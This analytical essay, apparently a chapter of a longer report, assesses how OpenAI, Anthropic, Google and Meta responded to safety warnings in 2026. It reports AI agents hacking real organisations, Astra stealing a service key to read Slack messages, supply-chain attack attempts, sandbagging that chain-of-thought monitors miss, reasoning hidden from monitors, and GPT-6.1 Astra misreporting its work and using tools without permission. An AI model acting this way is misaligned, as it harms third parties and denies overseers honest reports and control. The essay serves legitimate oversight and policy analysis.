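OpenAI's August changes did better at detection than at prevention. Containment failed again 23 days after the large run restarted, but this time staff knew while it was happening, and the reported damage was far smaller. The failure to stop the run promptly was a fault in the new procedure. Running today's monitors over records from before and after each fix, and publishing the number of break-outs per thousand runs, would measure progress more fairly. OpenAI has already searched millions of old runs in this way to study the causes of the July attack.

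Anthropic's record on persistence is also mixed. Its monitoring now covers tests it had neglected, but the recklessness seen in Mythos Preview returned in Mythos 5. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking test with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution, similar to the situations in which both companies' models had misbehaved.

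## GPT-6 Astra released with limits, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

While still dealing with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra with limits on how far most customers could use its hacking skills. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because that model was less honest and worse at staying within its permissions. OpenAI published a very long system card for GPT-6 Astra but very little about GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can examine the release much more closely than the cancellation.

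### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

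On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and told the White House it planned to delay the release.

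OpenAI then ran tests to settle the question. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, told it to find a way in, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that worked on a build without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to make it work on the official release. In a similar test on an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

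The outside evidence was less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, describes large gains on all but the hardest challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any of the seven in the top category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to justify a lower rating for Astra, but it didn't.

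This response does very well on the test of whether an action is linked to the warning. OpenAI named the finding, and its framework had specified a response to that finding before anyone knew how Astra would perform. No such rule had required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

### What the limits changed

The ordinary version of Astra refuses most advanced security work. OpenAI at first gave access for such work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI found that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

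But the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 5% and 90%. OpenAI already had a stricter version for the public and a looser one for vetted users, so restricting Astra largely extended an existing policy to a more dangerous model. The better evidence on the test of difference is that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. However, it has not published the original schedule, and outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

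OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking AI that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the test is a reasonable check of whether Astra also refuses kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Four private organisations tried to find serious jailbreaks in the full product and found none. OpenAI's own automated search found some new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it addressed.

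These measures mostly protect against malicious users. The new monitor for customers' use of Astra addresses the model's own behaviour, which the restriction on Mythos Preview barely addressed. The monitor resembles the one OpenAI had extended inside the company in August, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects signs of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI says this uses significant computing power. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra can do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the work.

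### How Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The system card supports this with results from OpenAI and from Apollo. The first three rows below give results at the models' maximum reasoning setting.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
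| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Drew a serious flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36 of 100 (36%) | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra was not trained on them. The third imitates the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on traps of that kind, although it did penalise cheating in general during training. This is much stronger evidence of a general improvement than Anthropic had when Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped blackmailing people in a test that its training had closely imitated.

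For the coding tasks, OpenAI replayed its employees' past work with each model, much as Williams and colleagues had replayed ChatGPT conversations. Serious flags marked actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At Astra's rate, a million coding tasks would produce about 630 of them. In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, a fault that Anthropic had seen in early versions of Mythos Preview.

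Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes these results harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so evaluation awareness visible in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. Evaluation awareness that did not appear in Astra's reasoning might explain some of it.

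Apollo was more doubtful about its own results, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had three days with a nearly final version, and 50.6% of samples at the maximum setting mentioned being in a test. Apollo's conclusion greatly weakens the most dramatic comparison in the table. Still, OpenAI published the caveat and, unlike Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, had Apollo test a nearly final version before launch.

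On 9 September OpenAI updated the system card to warn that a test with no failures does not show that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket had already drawn the same conclusion from the original card.

### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Overseers read it, usually with the help of another AI, to find out what the model is trying to do. *Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well they can do this. It matters most when a model's actions look innocent. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers look the same whether it lacks the skills or is hiding them, but its reasoning may show which.

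To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a model tasks where OpenAI can independently verify what the model did, such as whether it cheated on a coding problem. A monitor then tries to determine this from the model's reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both. The score is the share of cases of misbehavior the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero.

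Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the model's reasoning, and generally when it saw everything. Much of the decline came from Astra writing less, because it can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

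Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following odd rules for how they wrote their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the quiz question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

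The concern is only about Astra's ability to evade the monitor, and most of the worrying results appeared when OpenAI told it to do so. In one test, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases for Astra and nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly.

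More troublingly, Astra did not need to be told to hide its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to attack an off-limits target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack. Astra also seemed unable to disguise long reasoning as text about something else, so the danger is probably greatest for misbehaviour that takes little written thought and leaves no obvious trace, such as deliberately failing a test.

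Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning to any significant degree.

### Did the decline change the release?

OpenAI disclosed the decline on launch day, including in its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary that far more people will have read than the system card. It released Astra on the grounds that the model had done better than Sol on the alignment tests. It did not say that the decline had caused any delay or limit on access. The closest it came to changing the release conditions was saying that it had no current plans to offer a setting in which Astra does not reason in writing.

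The new monitor doesn't count as a response to the decline either. OpenAI introduced it to catch misaligned actions in general, and the decline makes it less effective because it relies partly on Astra's reasoning.

OpenAI's justification is also partly circular, because in the simulated coding tasks a monitor judged Astra's behaviour partly by reading its reasoning. A model that revealed less misconduct in its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The justification is stronger for tests that count actions, such as the attacks on off-limits systems, where more than half of Sol's runs failed and none of Astra's did. Astra was also easier to judge from its actions alone than Sol was. Astra therefore probably did behave better, but the halving of serious flags doesn't reliably measure how much better.

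On the public record, OpenAI investigated the decline thoroughly, described it frankly and planned research into the cause, but released the model much as it would have done without the warning. A reasonable defence is that an ability to hide misbehaviour does little harm in a model that rarely misbehaves. OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises, but it did not say what the limit was. A limit without a number would not have stopped NASA's engineers from judging each new round of O-ring damage tolerable.

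### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute had a particular reason to worry about models that leave their assigned task. In August it reported that agents in its own tests had taken 19 actions beyond what it had allowed, across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The institute tested Astra in a simulation instead. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models produced all the responses from tools and websites, so Astra could not reach anything real. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would stay within the exercise or attempt a *supply-chain attack*, putting harmful code into software that other people's programs depend on.

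When the instructions did not address internet access, Astra carried out such activity in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra often reasoned about the limits of its task before exceeding them. It tried to get permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

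Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, sometimes with good reason. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in one, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. But the Claude models that broke into real organisations had also treated real systems as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection against real attacks.

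The UK AI Security Institute published its own report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. It found more of this activity in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

The comparison with Sol seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is the better aligned model. Some of the difference may come from skill, because a weaker model may be less able to carry out such an attack. The rest may come from how clearly the tests stated their limits. Astra did very well when a reviewer had just refused its request or the instructions ruled something out, and much worse when it had to infer that something was off limits. Assistants often have to infer this, because most people who give them a task don't list everything they must not do.

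The 12% and 0.4% figures were in the system card, so OpenAI knew about them when it released Astra. The public comparison with Sol came later. OpenAI did not name any change it made in response to the institute's findings, although its new monitor might well stop an attack of this kind. The institute's work is therefore good outside evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does not confirm that OpenAI's safeguards would contain that behaviour.

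### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing numbers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Explaining the cancellation to the *Wall Street Journal*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest, in that it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls *scope authorisation*, which means keeping to the actions a user has permitted. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model used external tools and services without asking for permission.

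News organisations disagreed about how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release the model. The Romanian news agency Mediafax noted in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* that OpenAI gave no new date, which fits the second description better.

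In these accounts, OpenAI gave no failure rates, did not say what score would have been good enough, and mentioned no outside test. Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released was not enough to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

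The missing numbers matter because OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, its best-behaved model. On the test in which models met a warning or an access barrier, Sol failed 64% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 19%. What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra is compatible with a failure rate of either 30% or 80%. At 30%, it would have been clearly worse than its predecessor but would have failed less than half as often as Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI would then have applied a stricter standard than before, the opposite of what happened at NASA. At 80%, almost any company would have cancelled the launch.

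### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have sold well. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The model was also better at writing and less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", which Mint explains as slacking off when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at the first obstacle. OpenAI therefore withheld a model with improvements customers wanted, which it had not been willing to do when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

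OpenAI had planned a release month and products for GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling the release is much stronger evidence that it acted on a warning than withholding an early snapshot would be. There were no such plans for the snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo tested or the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

But OpenAI did not give up everything by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget, it will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, with further reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. It also had other new products to sell: GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September.

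On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI was therefore giving customers an agent that works for long periods without supervision while withholding a model that had become worse at staying within its permissions.

OpenAI had tested dots for this problem. In one test, a dot did a series of related tasks, and the limits on what it could do often changed without the user saying so. It exceeded its limits in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. These breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, had limited consequences, and OpenAI saw no severe ones. In a separate test, the dots adapted correctly in all 17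 cases where somebody explicitly changed their permissions. The UK institute also found that Astra obeyed explicit limits but sometimes missed implied ones.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but still gave its agents more independence by launching dots, so the cancellation is weak evidence of whether the overall risk from its products went down. The launch does not show that OpenAI was insincere about GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can reasonably accept one model's rate of failure and reject a higher one.

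### Was the cancellation good publicity?

OpenAI had several reasons to want to look careful that week. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont noted that its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI also contributed to the coverage, since Jain gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview for its report.

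Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". That is milder than accusing OpenAI of cancelling a model for publicity. The accusation would be plausible if OpenAI already had another reason to drop the model, such as disappointing performance or a shortage of computing power, and chose to cite safety. The pause that began on 25 September is another possible reason, because it covered testing as well as training and could have made an October launch difficult.

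Poor performance is a weak explanation, since the model had reportedly improved at the work customers pay for. The pause might explain a postponement, but OpenAI cancelled the launch and named faults in this particular model. The announcement was also awkward advertising, because OpenAI told software developers about to attend its annual conference that its newest model was less honest than the one they were using, and gave up a new model it could have promoted to them.

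Publicity still makes the cancellation weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, 30% of heeding developers and 3% of absorbing ones would withhold a release, so a withheld release raised a reader's estimate that the developer had heeded the warning from 50% to 91%. If the prospect of good publicity raised the 3% to 10%, the estimate would rise only to 75%. A similar discount seems reasonable here. OpenAI probably withheld the model mainly because of the test results, and the publicity probably made the decision easier.

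The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra does well on link and difference. OpenAI named the faults, the official responsible for safety explained them before the planned launch, and the company gave up a release. It also kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode, that deception could block a launch, when doing so required a sacrifice. This is encouraging evidence of persistence, but one case can't show what OpenAI will do when a rival is ahead.

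There is no outside confirmation that the faults were as serious as OpenAI said. A model the public can't use needs less outside testing than a released one, but an outsider could still have checked this. The cancellation also leaves open whether OpenAI's own staff could keep using the model.

How broad the fix is depends on what OpenAI does with the base model. Engadget reported that OpenAI would look for the root cause as well as retrain. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed "does not necessarily address the underlying issue", which is the risk of fixing only the tested scenarios. A useful root-cause report would give the failure rates of Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, identify the change in training that made the model worse, and show what happened when OpenAI reversed it. The most informative test of a successor built on the same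 base would be one like the UK institute's, in which nobody tells the model where its limits are.

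## Delays and findings that cannot be matched: Google, Meta and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI gave few details about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it named the model's faults and cancelled the launch because of them. That autumn, three other companies gave the public only partial accounts. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into real companies, but its response is unclear. Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security. Anthropic postponed training its next model and said no incident had prompted the delay.

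### Gemini's break-ins

In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems while Google was testing how well it could hack. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Neither method takes much skill, so the break-ins are better evidence of what the model was willing to do than of how well it could hack. Even its willingness is uncertain if Gemini believed, as Claude had in similar tests, that everything around it was simulated.

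KTVU mentions no change that Google made to the model, its tests or its release plans. Any change would be hard to judge without knowing when Google learned of the break-ins. Google might have known in May, fixed the cause within days and not announced it, which would be heeding. It might have known and carried on as before, which would be absorption. Or it might have found out only when the *Journal* called, in which case its monitoring had missed three break-ins for four months. This last possibility is plausible, since Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only when it searched old records in July.

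Which Gemini model Google was testing also matters. If the public could already use that model in May, the test was a pre-release warning only about the next one.

The newspaper's role should lower a reader's confidence only somewhat, because Google confirmed the break-ins and explained how they happened. A company may have a good reason to wait, such as giving victims time to change their passwords, but that shouldn't take four months.

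Outsiders sometimes don't know which developer's response to judge. KTVU reports that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Meta's incident and Meta's delay

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had let the model reach the internet. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported.

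The delay may not have been Meta's response to the break-in, because Muse is a family of models and the two statements may concern different ones. "Safety and security" could also refer to misuse by customers or to the theft of the model's weights. Unless a reader knows which model Meta held back, for how long, and what its testers had found, the delay provides almost no evidence on link or difference. Zuckerberg also had a reason to describe the delay favourably, since he was using it to argue that companies can manage these risks themselves.

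Meta's explanation of the August incident is incomplete as well. The misconfiguration explains how the model got onto the internet, but not why it attacked a company once there. In the FDA's terms, closing the connection would be a correction, while a corrective action would also have to address the model's readiness to attack. If Meta delayed the same model to retrain it, that would be a good example of heeding, and Meta could show that this was the reason for the delay by publishing a paragraph about it.

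### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic described its measures in much more detail. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law on advanced AI and listed the measures Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Three of these hold back the company's own work.

| Measure | Anthropic's reason | What could continue |
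|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Postpone the general release of some frontier models | Its systems for detecting and preventing misuse were not good enough | Release of other models |
| Keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training | To take a first step against AI that builds its own successors without human involvement | Research on safety, security and alignment |

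Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. The company set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was also assessing whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

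Anthropic paused the release of some frontier models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That is narrower than the pause Scripps News described, which covered the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause began after that or it does not cover every new model.

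According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Anthropic postponed the launches because its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. So the pause, like the restriction on Mythos Preview, was about what people might do with a model rather than how the model behaves. Anthropic presumably had evidence that the safeguards fell short, but without seeing it, outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards need to improve before the models come out.

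### Precaution without a warning

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the training delay. Amodei said Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. He added that Anthropic was not responding to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

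If we take him at his word, Anthropic's delay was not a response to a warning, so it doesn't count as heeding one. An airline that grounds its fleet for extra inspections when nothing has gone wrong loses money and may well prevent a crash, but the grounding doesn't show that the airline listens to its mechanics. Similarly, Anthropic's delay may be sincere, expensive and wise, but it provides little evidence of what the company will do the next time a tester advises against deployment.

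A much shorter delay is better evidence on that question. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report about the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, shortly before the launch, members of Amodei's safety team told him that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he delayed the launch for further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The warning concerned capability rather than behaviour, but it was about a specific model and danger, and it caused the delay.

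Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October 2026 described four cases in which models had got into real computer systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In one of them, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed somebody's personal data. Anthropic's summer pauses were a response to incidents of this kind, but by Amodei's account the November delay was not.

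However, he ruled out only incidents, not worrying test results or employees' doubts about what the next model would be like. If either of these influenced the decision, Anthropic did heed a warning, and it could publish a dated record to show that.

### How anyone could verify the delay

Before the essay, Anthropic had told investors in the October filing that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. It also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay in the filing is probably the one in the essay. If so, the filing makes it harder to dismiss the delay as invented for publicity. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

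Anthropic cited theft as its reason in October and added alignment in November. Both reasons may be true, but they concern different risks, because a restricted computing cluster protects a model from theft without making it more honest.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an employee knowing the whole schedule and being willing to take the risk.

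Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have roughly the access of an employee, could check the original start date and what Anthropic's chips were doing in the meantime. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Checking a start date would expose very little of that property.

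The end of the delay is also hard to judge. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date for a decision but leaves the standard to Anthropic. A useful condition would be set before the work begins and would name a test score or a kind of attack that the new security has to withstand.

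### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison doesn't show whether the delay also reduced the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The median for the delay in pretraining was only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can use what it learns when it starts the postponed run.

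The 14-day wait is less prominent but might achieve more if it lasted. Lifland's median estimate is that, if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are very uncertain forecasts of something that has never happened, and they don't count the benefit of better security.

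Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short. Six generations of models, each with its own wait, would add only 84 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic adopted is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for everyone. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should not make its own delay depend on what competitors do.

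Investors did not treat the essay as bad news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped, and according to WPXI they closed up $14.57 at $106.45. The rise is only weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little. If Anthropic had disclosed the same delay in October, investors had already known about it for a month. The essay also proposed regulation, which might have pleased shareholders in a company large enough to comply easily.

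The timing of the rise makes it even harder to interpret. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before and stood at $98.85 in early trading that Monday. Slightly more than half of the day's gain therefore came later. Tech Trenches says that index funds had to buy the stock at the close because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it. If that is right, some of the buying was not a response to the delay.

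### The employees who doubted any release would be safe

Six days before the essay, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Sources said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

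This would be a serious pre-release warning, but the sources were unnamed, and the article does not identify a model, a test or a failure rate. "Many" employees could mean fifty or a thousand. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not be typical of their colleagues.

Still, more than two dozen people is a lot for one article, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's published tests lend some support to the claim about hidden reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra wrote much less when it had information that a monitor was reading. The article is good evidence of a serious debate inside both companies, but it can't show how dangerous any particular model was.

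OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed to the delay in pretraining. Neither reply really matches the warning. The employees were worried about existing models, but Anthropic had delayed one it had not yet begun to train. OpenAI's new requirements might well cover the existing models, but they might not slow any releases.

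### A withheld model is still in use

Incidents in 2026 support the Anthropic spokesperson's point that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for forbidden credentials inside Anthropic, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing or relying on it, but thieves could still copy the weights, and the model could still misbehave while it has access to the company's systems.

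A developer that withholds a model also keeps much of its value, because it can still use the model to build the next one. WPXI reported that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. The lost revenue therefore overstates what a company gives up by withholding its best model. Meanwhile, customers and independent researchers cannot look for the model's faults.

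The 14-day wait limits this kind of use only briefly, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The distinction between safety and capability research is often unclear. A better method of training a model to follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check that staff kept to the wait.

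When a developer withholds a model, outsiders should ask who inside the company can still use it, for what work and with what permissions. OpenAI did not answer these questions when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally. Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic could publish such an assessment for each model it postponed in November.

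### The changed promise to pause

An advance commitment would make all of these delays easier to judge. Anthropic once had a fairly clear one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, though the company said it would keep to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that neither had happened. He also argued that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose its credibility on the risks.

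Under the old promise, outsiders knew what Anthropic should do if it concluded that a model was unsafe. Now Anthropic can pause or continue without breaking its policy, unless it has a substantial lead. Amodei's statements make that condition hard to apply. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. In the November essay, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's original commitments may have applied in the spring if several months counts as a substantial lead, but they may never apply if it doesn't.

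The change makes a voluntary delay slightly more impressive, because Anthropic now has more freedom to carry on. While the promise stood, a failure to pause could count as a breach. The public record is now more selective, because outsiders hear about the delays Anthropic announces but not the ones it considers and rejects.

The best argument for the change is that a looser promise might lead to franker findings, though perhaps also to less predictable responses. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy, wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. This is believable, since few people want to write the report that halts their company. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepted much of Anthropic's logic but still regretted losing the clear principle that developers should not build what they cannot confidently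 make safe. He added that it would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" make a commitment alone than to say it "cannot".

Anthropic had revised a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 standard by the time it had a model that required ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, seven months before the launch. Companies should be able to correct a bad rule, but readers should judge a company's response to a warning against the version in force when the warning arrived. They should also be suspicious of a rule that changes just before it would apply.

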